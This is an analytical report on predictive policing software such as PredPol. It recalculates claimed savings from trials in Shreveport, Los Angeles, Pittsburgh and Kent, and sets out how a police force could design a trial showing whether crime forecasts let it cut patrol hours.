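PredPol's model still distributed officers most evenly on average in 75% of scenarios, because it started from a more even distribution. It also detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios, but by the last day the one-year density map detected the most in six of the eight.

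Concentrating officers reduced detection partly because of how the simulation worked. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so one officer would detect half of the crimes, two 75% and three 87.5%. A third officer in a neighbourhood therefore added much less than a first.

In Semsar and colleagues' simulation, police presence does not affect the amount of crime. The simulation can therefore show some neighbourhoods losing officers to others, but not whether crime rises in the neighbourhoods that lose them. In the scenarios without public reports, a neighbourhood with no officers had no recorded crimes. Police records in a real city could likewise make a place look safer after patrols leave, because no officers are there to find offences. As in an accuracy test, a force should count only crimes that the public reports.

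## Published savings claims recalculated

The best-documented claim that a crime forecast saved a police force money comes from Shreveport. RAND estimated that the three districts using the forecast spent $13,000 to $20,000 (6% to 10%) less on property-crime operations over seven months than the three control districts. The table shows RAND's best estimate.

| | Control districts | Treatment districts |
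|---|---|---|
| Officer hours | 5,999 | 5,233 |
| Average overtime pay per hour | $33.75 | $32.04 |
| Officers' pay | $202,455 | $167,649 |
| Extra work by analysts and records staff | None counted | $16,922 |
| Vehicles | $8,798 | $8,171 |
| Total | $211,253 | $192,742 |

The difference is $18,511, or 8.8%. The police had recorded the officer hours, but RAND had to estimate much of the rest. Nobody had logged how long analysts and records staff spent on the forecast, so RAND used interviews to estimate roughly 300 to 900 hours, with a best estimate of 582. For vehicle costs, it assumed five miles driven per hour of patrol, 55 cents a mile and 1.5 officers per car.

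The published range is too narrow because RAND subtracted its low estimate for the treatment districts from its low estimate for the control districts, and did the same with the high estimates. If the control districts' pay was at the bottom of its range while the analysts' hours were at the top, the saving was about $3,000. The opposite combination gives about $29,000.

About $10,000 of the best estimate of the saving comes from a difference in hourly pay that nobody measured. The control districts had not recorded their officers' ranks, so RAND assumed a rate. Its figure for officers below sergeant, $31.77, matches a simple average of the overtime rates for the six lower ranks. In the treatment districts, the two lowest-paid ranks worked most of the hours, so the real average below sergeant was about $30. If officers in both groups earned $32.04 an hour overall, the saving falls to about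 $8,200, or 4%, and it disappears if the highest estimate of analysts' time is also used.

### Whether Shreveport's forecast saved the hours

The treatment districts used 766 fewer officer hours than the control districts, but the forecast may not have been the reason. The control districts' total includes 2,688 hours worked by the citywide response unit, which the treatment districts could not call on during the trial. Excluding those hours, the control districts used 3,311 hours, so the treatment districts worked 58% more overtime of their own.

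The treatment districts also struggled to find officers after the summer. At their early pace of about 1,200 hours a month, they would have used 8,400 hours over the whole trial, 40% more than the control group. The apparent saving therefore depends on patrols that stopped for lack of officers.

RAND's comparison assumes that both groups of districts would have used the same number of hours without the forecast. RAND argues that this is reasonable because the districts had similar crime trends and Shreveport normally releases overtime money only after a surge in crime. By that reasoning, the estimated saving might be too low, since the treatment districts had about 10% more property crime than the control districts in the same months of 2011. But RAND could not check the assumption. With equal pay, the saving would disappear if the treatment districts normally used 4% fewer hours than the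 control districts, whose hours varied by much more than that from month to month.

RAND also describes the programme as costing less "without affecting crime", but the trial could not establish that crime was unaffected. The results cannot rule out that the programme led to 90 more property crimes per treatment district, in which case the police would have saved about $70 for each additional crime.

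No money came out of the police budget either. A federal grant paid for the treatment districts' overtime, and the police used the rest of the grant to continue the programme after the evaluation period. The estimate also excludes the year of planning and model development before the trial, and it counts software as free because the department already owned the licences. The summary on the report's back cover is more cautious than the text and says only that the programme probably cost no more than ordinary operations.

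### Los Angeles and the $17.3 million projection

Mohler and colleagues projected a much larger saving for Los Angeles, $17.3 million a year. They estimated that patrols using PredPol's map prevented 4.3 crimes per division per week, and multiplied this by an average police and court cost per crime, based on estimates by McCollister, French and Fang. The $17.3 million excludes the costs to victims and offenders, which those estimates also cover.

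| | Share of crimes | Police and court cost per crime | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft | 29.2% | $4,184 | $1,222 |
| Burglary | 18.4% | $4,465 | $822 |
| Theft from vehicles | 52.4% | $3,115 | $1,632 |
| All three | 100% | | $3,676 |

The paper prints the last share as 58.4%, which would make the total 106%, but its dollar figures match 52.4%. The rest of the sum is

4.3 crimes × $3,676 × 52 weeks × 21 divisions = $17.3 million

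This estimate compares patrols using the model's map with no patrol in the flagged boxes. The same method gives savings of $8.2 million for patrols using the analysts' maps, so at most $9.0 million could be due to the model's better map. That difference is very uncertain. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% interval from $32 million in favour of the model to $14 million in favour of the analysts.

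The $17.3 million estimate has a wide interval, from about $2.5 million to $32 million. That interval covers only statistical error, not the possibility that officers had more time to visit the boxes on days with less crime. The estimate also assumes that the other 18 divisions would have as much crime as the three in the trial, and that patrols there would work equally well.

### What the Los Angeles patrols would cost

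The projection does not subtract the cost of patrols. Officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the model's boxes in each division. Across 21 divisions, that is about 79,000 hours a year, or the full-time paid hours of 38 officers. At $37 an hour, the rate Fitzpatrick and colleagues used for Pittsburgh, the patrols would cost $2.9 million, or twice that with two officers in each car. The $2.9 million is far below the projected $17.3 million but slightly above the bottom of the interval.

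A larger problem is that the projection treats the average cost of a crime as money the city would save by preventing one more. That average includes detectives' and judges' salaries and building upkeep. If thieves break into four fewer cars in a division this week, the city still pays for all of these. It might save some overtime, and a large enough fall in crime over several years could let it employ fewer people, but the paper estimates neither effect.

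Police hours are a better unit for this comparison. The model's slope implies 0.978 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol, so

1,000 / 0.978 = 1,022 minutes, or about 17 hours per prevented crime

The 95% interval runs from 9 to 119 hours. Preventing a crime would free police capacity only if it saved the police more than 17 hours of other work. A burglary that leads to an arrest and a trial might take that long, but a theft from a car probably wouldn't if there is no suspect.

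Preventing these crimes would still benefit the victims, and including the costs to victims and offenders raises the projection to about $31 million. Mohler and colleagues describe their result as a saving both to society and to the police department, but the $17.3 million is neither, because it leaves out costs to victims and includes court costs that the police do not pay.

### Pittsburgh's $3.4 million in avoided crime

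Fitzpatrick and colleagues did subtract patrol costs. They estimated that Pittsburgh's hot spot patrols avoided $3.41 million in crime costs over a year and cost $287,000, a ratio of almost 12 to 1. The benefit comes from patrolled hot spots having 24 fewer serious violent crimes than hidden ones. The researchers valued those crimes with the same set of cost estimates as in Los Angeles, but this time used the full cost to victims and society.

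| | Cost per crime, 2018 dollars |
|---|---|
| Homicide | $10,548,448 |
| Rape | $282,738 |
| Aggravated assault | $125,671 |
| Robbery | $49,684 |

The paper does not list the 24 crimes by type, but the breakdown can be worked out from the published benefit. Twenty fewer aggravated assaults, three fewer rapes and one fewer robbery would be worth $3,411,318, which is within $10 of that figure. The patrolled and hidden hot spots must therefore have had the same number of homicides.

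This makes the ratio sensitive to a single homicide. One more in the patrolled hot spots would have turned the benefit into a loss of about $7 million, and one fewer would have raised it to about $14 million. Pittsburgh had 37 homicides that year, so a difference of one between two small groups of cells could easily be due to chance. Even with homicides excluded, the trial's interval runs from about 43 fewer crimes to two more, which corresponds to a range from a benefit of about $6 million to a small loss.

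The cost estimate is more reliable but somewhat low. The researchers took the average pay of officers below sergeant, added 20% for benefits, and divided by 2,080 paid hours a year to get $37.05 an hour. But officers spend some of those hours on leave or in training. If they were on patrol for 213 eight-hour days a year, as in the earlier roster example, an hour of patrol would cost about $45 and the programme about $350,000. Supervisors, cars, analysts and developing the models would add to that. These higher costs wouldn't change the conclusion much if the patrols really prevented 24 violent crimes.

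But the city could not spend the $3.4 million, because most of it is the value of harm that people would otherwise have suffered, and the police paid their officers the same wages either way. The programme's 7,744 hours equal a year's paid time for nearly four officers. Each prevented violent crime took about 320 patrol hours, so the patrols would free police time only if each prevented crime saved the force more than 320 hours of other work, which seems unlikely for most aggravated assaults.

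Property crime may also have fallen. The researchers' regression implies about 17 fewer property crimes in the patrolled hot spots, although this was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Including these crimes lowers the figure to about 190 hours per prevented crime but adds little to the monetary benefit, because preventing even 17 car thefts would be worth only about $220,000.

The benefit also differed between the two forecasting methods. Patrol time per hot spot was the same for both, so each method has half of the hours in the table.

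| | 12-month moving average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer serious violent crimes | 19 | 5 |
| Avoided crime costs | $2.70 million | $0.71 million |
| Patrol hours | 3,872 | 3,872 |
| Hours per prevented crime | 204 | 774 |
| Avoided costs per dollar of patrol | $19 | $5 |

The neural network's figures come from only five crimes, so its true benefit could be much larger or zero. But if a list based entirely on the moving average would have prevented five or six more crimes, as estimated earlier, spreading patrols more widely cost society about $0.8 million.

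The figures of 17 hours per crime in Los Angeles and 320 in Pittsburgh don't show that patrols were more efficient in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles figure covers car crime and burglary, which are far more common than the serious violence covered in Pittsburgh, so a patrol has more chances to prevent them. The Los Angeles figure also comes from a correlation between patrol time and crime, while Pittsburgh's comes from a randomized comparison.

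### The 2019 inspector general's review

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined PredPol six years after the Los Angeles trial ended, and after the department had made the software available in all 21 divisions. This gave the city a chance to check the projection against routine use. The department was getting the software for free at the time, so using it mainly took officers' time.

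The department's main tracking system recorded 28,264 hours in PredPol's boxes in 2018, about 36% of the hours the $17.3 million projection requires. This figure was doubtful because it depended on officers logging in when they entered a box and logging out when they left. PredPol's own system tracked the cars automatically by GPS, and its records often differed from the department's.

| Annual hours in PredPol boxes | Officers' log-ins | GPS |
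|---|---|---|
| Devonshire | 3,877 | 901 |
| Harbor | 9 | 373 |

In Devonshire, the calculated patrol hours per prevented crime would be four times as high with one system as with the other. In Harbor, the second system's figure would be about 40 times the first's.

The GPS data had problems too. In January 2019, the system recorded 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes, totaling about 1,294 hours. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving through or past. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility, and so did the box with the second-highest total time. The system also recorded five visits of more than ten hours each, but according to the unit logs, the officers were answering calls and doing other work during those hours, mostly some distance away.

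If January was typical, the GPS total would be about 15,000 hours a year, a fifth of what the projection assumed. The average visit lasted about three minutes, compared with 20 in the trial, although officers logged the trial visits by hand. The department therefore probably never came close to the projected level of patrol across the city.

The Office of the Inspector General found that these discrepancies made it difficult to judge whether PredPol reduced crime. It recommended that the department reconcile the two systems, keep police buildings out of the boxes, and seek independent evaluations. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that in October 2019 the president of the police commission asked the inspector general to keep monitoring the programme to evaluate its effectiveness. After more than seven years of use, the department could not reliably say how many hours its officers had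 spent following the forecasts, though the review is not evidence that the software failed.

### Before-and-after claims

The Los Angeles data don't show that more time in the boxes reduced vehicle crime, though they could easily have been presented that way. Recorded time in the boxes rose by 41% from 2017 to 2018, and vehicle crime fell by 3%. The fall was probably too large to be random variation, since the city has tens of thousands of these crimes a year. But vehicle crime might have fallen anyway because of other policing, better car security or a wider trend.

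The same review shows why a comparison area matters. In Operation LASER, a separate Los Angeles programme, local commanders approved hot spots for extra patrol. Violent crime in those zones fell by 5% in 2018, but it also fell by 4% elsewhere in the same divisions. Changes in patrol time didn't explain the changes in crime well. In the last quarter, patrol time in the zones was 17% lower than a year earlier, but violent crime was also 9% lower.

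To test the 3% claim for PredPol, an analyst would need weekly counts of vehicle crime for every cell over several years, each day's list of flagged cells, and GPS records that exclude parked patrol cars. The analyst could then compare cells that just made the list with similar cells that just missed it. If crime fell equally in both, there would be little reason to credit the patrols with the drop.

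Kent Police made a similar claim for PredPol in England. The BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software* reports that street violence fell by 6% during a four-month trial in Medway, and that the force then introduced the software across the county in April 2013. Crime rose in the first year, and police said at the time that this was because officers didn't know how to use the software. That may be true, but a force can't find out whether the software works if it attributes falls in crime to the software and rises to a lack of training.

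A 6% fall over four months could also be chance. Even if violent incidents occur independently, a fall of that size would be statistically significant only if Medway had at least about 2,100 of them in the comparison period. Testing the claim would require the actual counts, counts for the same four months in several earlier years, and figures for the rest of Kent from before police used the software there. It would also require patrol logs to check whether officers had visited the flagged places more often than before.

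The British neighbourhood pilots planned for the government's new crime map could come close to their target of a 30% reduction without having any effect, if neighbourhoods are chosen just after crime was unusually high. Suppose a neighbourhood averages 20 robberies a quarter and joins the programme after a quarter with 28. If robberies return to their average, they fall by 29% without any help from the police. Officials would need to keep the full list of neighbourhoods they considered, with several years of crime counts for each, so that researchers could see how much crime fell in places with similarly high crime that were not selected.

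### Why Kent ended its contract

Kent was the first force in England and Wales to use PredPol. It let the contract lapse in March 2018 after about five years. KentOnline reported that the system cost £100,000 a year and that a review of its cost and effectiveness informed the decision. Superintendent John Phillips said the software had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was harder to show that using this information had reduced crime.

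The decision had other causes. Phillips said the force was adopting a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses, and wanted to explore alternatives that covered both traditional and emerging crime. The chairman of the local Police Federation, which represents officers, said the software had been really useful to him as a neighbourhood inspector. But crime was rising and resources were shrinking, so officers had less time to use it. PredPol's chief executive called Kent a "customer on pause".

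A single incident convinced some officers that the software worked. A sergeant in Medway had sent constables to areas the software suggested, even when its suggestions did not match their local knowledge. That night they found a mother and child who had been sexually assaulted, and they later arrested a suspect nearby. One night can't show how often the software sent patrols to the right place, or how often they would have gone there without it.

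Kent could have roughly estimated what it got for its £100,000 PredPol licence. In the silent tests in Maidstone and Sevenoaks, PredPol's boxes captured 34 more crimes than the analyst's in 58 days, a rate of about 214 a year. If patrols prevented a fifth of those, using PredPol's boxes would prevent about 43 more crimes a year in the two divisions. With no benefit elsewhere in Kent, the licence would cost about £2,300 per additional crime prevented. Similar gains in other divisions would lower that figure, while comparing PredPol with a 12-month crime count instead of the analyst's boxes would probably raise it.

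### Comparators, costs and savings

The table sets out what each claim would need to include before a police force could treat it as a saving.

| Claim | Comparator | Costs omitted | Type of saving shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport: $13,000 to $20,000 less over seven months | Districts using ordinary crime maps and a citywide response unit | Planning, model development, software already owned | None established; the police spent the remaining money on continuing the programme |
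| Los Angeles: $17.3 million a year | No patrol in the flagged boxes | About 79,000 patrol hours a year, software | None; a projection from average costs per crime |
| Pittsburgh: $3.4 million in avoided crime costs | Similar hot spots with ordinary policing | Supervisors, cars, analysts, model development | No cash or released hours; probably more crime prevented with the same hours |
| Los Angeles: 3% less vehicle crime in 2018 | The previous year | About 8,300 additional patrol hours | None |
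| Kent: 6% less street violence in four months | Not stated, probably an earlier period | £100,000 a year for the system, patrol time | None |

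## Designing a trial that could show a saving

A police force that wants to know whether a forecast would let it manage with fewer patrol hours has to cut hours somewhere and measure what happens. None of the four American trials deliberately cut hours. They changed the officers' map or added patrols, so they were poorly suited to showing a cashable saving, whatever happened to crime.

A better protocol starts with a silent test of the forecast. If the forecast passes, the force runs a field trial that varies both the map and the hours. It should set the rules for both stages before it sees any results. The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) describes the May 2026 revision of its evaluation manual, under which evaluations are now expected to be transparent by default. That includes preregistration (publishing the plan in advance), in proportion to the size of the project.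 The manual is for central government, but a police force could also publish its plan in advance.

### The decision and the most it could save

The plan should specify which decision the forecast will change. In the earlier example of a city with 10,000 cells and 200 crimes a week, officers spend 15 minutes in each of 50 cells on every shift, or about 260 hours a week. The plan could specify that the forecast will replace the 12-month moving average as the source of the weekly list, and that if the forecast succeeds, the force will pay for 52 fewer patrol hours a week, a cut of one-fifth.

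The force can then work out the most it could save before it buys anything. Over a year, 52 hours a week comes to about 2,700 hours, or about $100,000 at the $37 an hour used in the Pittsburgh study. If the software, training and analysts' time would cost more than that, the plan can't save money, so the force doesn't need a trial to test for a saving.

The hours must also be ones the force could stop paying for, such as overtime or a dedicated team's hours, rather than time between calls.

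### When to stop after the silent test

The force should stop after the silent test if the forecast doesn't capture enough more crimes than the moving average to be worth its cost. One way to set that margin, in crimes per week, is

margin = C / (52 × s × v)

where C is the yearly cost of the forecast, s is the share of captured crimes that patrols prevent, and v is the most the force would pay to prevent one crime. With a cost of $100,000, 20% prevention and a limit of $2,000 per crime, the margin is 4.8, or about five extra crimes a week. The model in the earlier example, which captured 14 crimes a week against the moving average's 13, would fail.

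Suppose a stronger model captures 18 crimes a week and its list shares 30 cells with the moving average's. In the 20 cells that differ, the model captures nine crimes a week and the moving average captures four. A 26-week test would then estimate the gain to within about 1.4 crimes a week. The force could require an estimated gain of at least five crimes a week before going further. If the model falls short, the force keeps the moving average without having changed any patrols.

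### Varying the map and the hours

Testing the map requires officers to patrol the same number of cells for the same planned time and in the same way, whichever list they receive. The lists should look identical, as they did in Los Angeles, so that officers and supervisors don't know which method produced them.

The chief has to set the tactics for every command. RAND reports that the project team in Shreveport didn't have permission to tell district commanders how to use the predictions, and the two commands ended up running different programmes.

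Testing a saving requires a second comparison, in which some patrols get fewer hours. The force needs to test both the forecast and the moving average at full and reduced hours, which makes four combinations. Comparing only the forecast at reduced hours with the moving average at full hours would not be enough, because if the forecast did just as well with fewer hours, the moving average might have done so too.

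| | Full hours | Reduced hours |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average list | Current service | Shows whether the force could cut hours without the forecast |
| Forecast list | Shows whether the forecast prevents more crime | Shows whether the force could cut hours with the forecast |

Service at reduced hours has to pass a non-inferiority test for crime, response times and backlog. If it passes with both the forecast list and the moving-average list, the force can save the hours without buying software. If it passes only with the forecast list, the forecast may have made the saving possible, but one list can pass and the other narrowly fail by chance. The force should therefore test directly whether cutting hours did more harm with the moving average than with the forecast.

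The reduced hours must be removed from the patrol budget or assigned to a named job elsewhere. Otherwise officers may keep patrolling without recording it. Someone outside the project should check response times every month and have the authority to restore the hours if response times exceed a limit set in the plan.

The main analysis should compare periods according to the list and patrol hours the force assigned, even if officers didn't complete every patrol. Comparing days by how much officers actually patrolled would repeat the flaw in the 7.4% figure from Los Angeles.

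### Randomizing by day, week or district

| What the force randomizes | Used in | Main risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Los Angeles | Patrols on one day affect crime on the next |
| Weeks, with areas switching | Pittsburgh | Effects carry over into the next week or across the boundary between areas |
| Districts | Shreveport, Philadelphia | Officers, information and crime move between districts |

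Randomizing by day gives the most units, and the same officers work under both maps. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of a patrol lasts about two hours, which would make carry-over from one day to the next small. But an arrest can keep an offender off the streets for weeks, and offenders may take a while to notice that police visit a street more often. In a daily trial, some of those effects would be counted under the wrong map, making the two maps look more alike than they are. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding buffer days between conditions or randomizing by week, either of which would make the trial longer.

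Weekly switching reduces the carry-over and still compares each area with itself. In Pittsburgh, Fitzpatrick and colleagues excluded cells in one half of a zone if they bordered hot spots in the other half, in case the patrols affected both. A force could also exclude the first day of each week, losing a seventh of its data. Pittsburgh's areas alternated strictly after a random start, so a fortnightly pattern such as payday could coincide with the patrols in any one area. Randomising the order within each pair of weeks would prevent that.

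District trials suit changes that are hard to reverse every week, such as a new roster. But what happens in one district can affect another. In Shreveport, treatment districts borrowed officers from elsewhere, and commanders attended department-wide meetings on crime figures, so control districts may have heard about the forecasts. Philadelphia controlled access better by giving each district its own login and blocking the control districts from the software.

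To test the four combinations above, a force could switch the list weekly and the hours every eight weeks, choosing the order of both at random. Each district would then work under all four combinations, and officers would know their shifts in advance.

### Why earlier trials had so little power

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. RAND calculated a power of 10% to 30% for the Shreveport trial, and crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to reach 80%. The true power may have been even lower, because the calculations treat 42 monthly counts as separate observations although the police randomized only six districts.

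Philadelphia had more districts but tiny target areas. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020), by two of the trial's researchers, examines this problem. A papal visit in September 2015 kept the police from extending the property-crime phase beyond about 90 days. In the five control districts, the flagged cells had a property crime on about 15 of 450 shifts, compared with 6 of 450 in the marked-car districts. The trial had little chance of detecting this 60% difference.

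Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated how much other designs would have helped if the marked cars really did cut crime by 60%. They used a standard formula and a simulation based on the trial's records.

| Design | Power, formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| 15 marked-car districts instead of 5 | 24% | 36% |
| 46 districts instead of 10 | 32% | 63% |
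| Target areas 5 times larger | 36% | over 99% |
| Target areas 15 times larger | 85% | over 99% |

Doubling the trial's length barely helped because lasting differences between a few districts don't average out over time. The simulation probably understates the benefit of a longer trial, since it created the extra 90 days by copying the first 90, so chance differences couldn't even out. A trial in which districts switch between conditions would gain more from running longer, because it compares each district with itself.

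The results for larger areas are too optimistic. They assume that one car would still cut crime by 60% while covering 15 times as much ground, and that the added cells would have as much crime as those the software ranked highest.

The Pittsburgh trial also recorded too few crimes. An 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall would have required about 220 serious violent crimes in the hidden hot spots, but there were only 95 in a year.

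### How many weeks a 5% difference takes

Suppose a force compares two maps in an area that averages 58 crimes a week, the figure Mohler and colleagues give for burglary and vehicle crime in a Los Angeles division. A 5% difference is 2.9 crimes a week. In Shreveport, the variance of the monthly counts was two to three times the mean. Taking twice the mean gives a variance of 116. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of weeks needed with each map is

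2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 116 / 2.9² = about 217

The trial would need 434 weeks in total, or more than eight years in one area. If it ran in six such areas at once, it could finish in about 72 weeks. With the same assumption about variance, a trial measuring serious violence across all of Pittsburgh, at 28 crimes a week, would take about 17 years.

A better map is also unlikely to cut an area's total crime by anywhere near 5%. In the silent test in Southwest Division, PredPol's boxes captured 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's captured 2.1%. If patrols prevented a fifth of the crimes in the boxes, switching maps would reduce the division's crime by about 0.5%. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes 100 times as much data, or about 43,000 weeks. If all 43 police forces in England and Wales each supplied ten areas of this size, the trial would take almost two years.

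A force needs far less data if it counts crime only in cells that appear on one list but not the other. Cells on both lists get patrols either way, so their crimes add noise without helping the comparison. In the example with the stronger model, the cells on only one list would have 11.2 crimes in a week when officers used the forecast and 12.2 when they used the moving average, again assuming 20% prevention. If crimes occur independently, detecting that difference takes about 370 weeks of data, compared with about 6,300 if the force counts crime across the whole city. One city would need about seven years, but eight similar cities pooling their data would need about 46 weeks.

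The software and the analyst must each produce a list every week, including the list that officers don't see. The force should also report total crime, because a count of crime in the disputed cells misses crime that moves elsewhere. But in most cities that result will be too imprecise to settle the question.

A larger cut in hours is also easier to test. Suppose the benefit of patrol is proportional to its hours. Cutting patrols by one-fifth would then raise crime in the stronger model's cells from 14.4 to 15.1 a week, and one city would need about 17 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Cutting them by half would raise crime there to 16.2 a week, which the city could detect in less than three years. A force may reasonably refuse to risk that much extra crime, but it can't establish the smaller saving by itself.

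### Pooling trials across forces

PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing in England and Wales, could organise a shared trial. It opened on 10 June 2026. It has £75 million over three years and about 50 staff to test and roll out tools for all 43 forces, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *New AI centre to free up frontline time*.

Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* reports that the centre will oversee tests of accuracy and bias before deployment. For a crime forecast, these tests could replace the silent stage, but they wouldn't show whether patrols prevent more crime or whether a force can cut hours. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* describes a separate study that recommends independent national evaluation of AI tools beyond facial recognition.

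Forces that pool their data need the same cell size, crime definitions, baseline and rules for switching lists. Their crime rates can differ, because the trial compares each area with itself. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells evaluators to consider experiments before other methods. It suggests randomizing when each user gets access, which would suit a national rollout. Forces waiting for the software could serve as controls, provided they record the same data from the start.

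### Outcomes that are easier to measure than crime

A trial can often measure response times more precisely than crime, because police answer far more calls than there are crimes in the flagged cells. Suppose a district answers 200 urgent calls a week, and response times have a standard deviation of eight minutes. Detecting a 30-second change in the average would take about 4,000 calls, or 20 weeks, under each condition. It would take longer if delays cluster on busy days, but probably still far less time than comparing crime would.

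Faster responses don't show that the forecast worked, because officers may have skipped the hot spots and stayed free for calls. Ratcliffe and colleagues warn that in Philadelphia, assigning a car to the flagged cells may have slowed responses elsewhere in the district. The force should therefore measure response times for the whole district.

Payroll records show exactly how many hours of overtime a force paid for, but not why the number changed. In Shreveport, for example, overtime fell because officers were unavailable. GPS records can show whether patrols reached the cells, but not whether they prevented any crime.

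If the force says it has freed up staff time, it also has to show how staff used that time. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation*, guidance for British forces on testing AI tools, recommends asking users to record their hours and activities, or interviewing some of them about how their work changed. Logs are better because an interview can't establish whether an officer gained 20 minutes a shift or 40.

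### What the contract should require

Several earlier evaluations failed to answer basic questions because nobody had kept the records. A force has the most influence over its supplier before it signs, so the contract should cover at least these points:

- The supplier stores the score of every cell for every forecast, with the time, software version and settings, and gives the force a copy it can read without the supplier's software. The records would then survive a change of owner, unlike HunchLab's log files.
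- The supplier doesn't change the model during the trial without telling the evaluators. If it must release a new version, weekly switching allows them to compare that version with the moving average over the same period.
- The force keeps raw GPS records for every patrol car and location records for foot patrols.
- Outside evaluators get the forecasts, crime reports, dispatch records and payroll data, and can publish without the supplier's approval.
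- The supplier states all its charges, including setup, training, support and data storage. The force separately records the hours of analysts, supervisors and technical staff.
- The force can leave without penalty if the forecast fails the silent test.

The force should start keeping its own records several months before the trial. RAND lacked such figures for Shreveport and recommended collecting them in future. The UK government's AI guidance also advises documenting current practice before introducing a new system. For patrols, that means recording where officers already go, how long they stay, and what they do there.

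Paying for independent evaluation can be difficult. The College of Policing lists public funding sources, including the Home Office, and suggests that forces ask suppliers to contribute, since a good result would help them sell to other forces. Because of that commercial interest, a supplier that contributes shouldn't choose the evaluators, the baseline or the outcomes.
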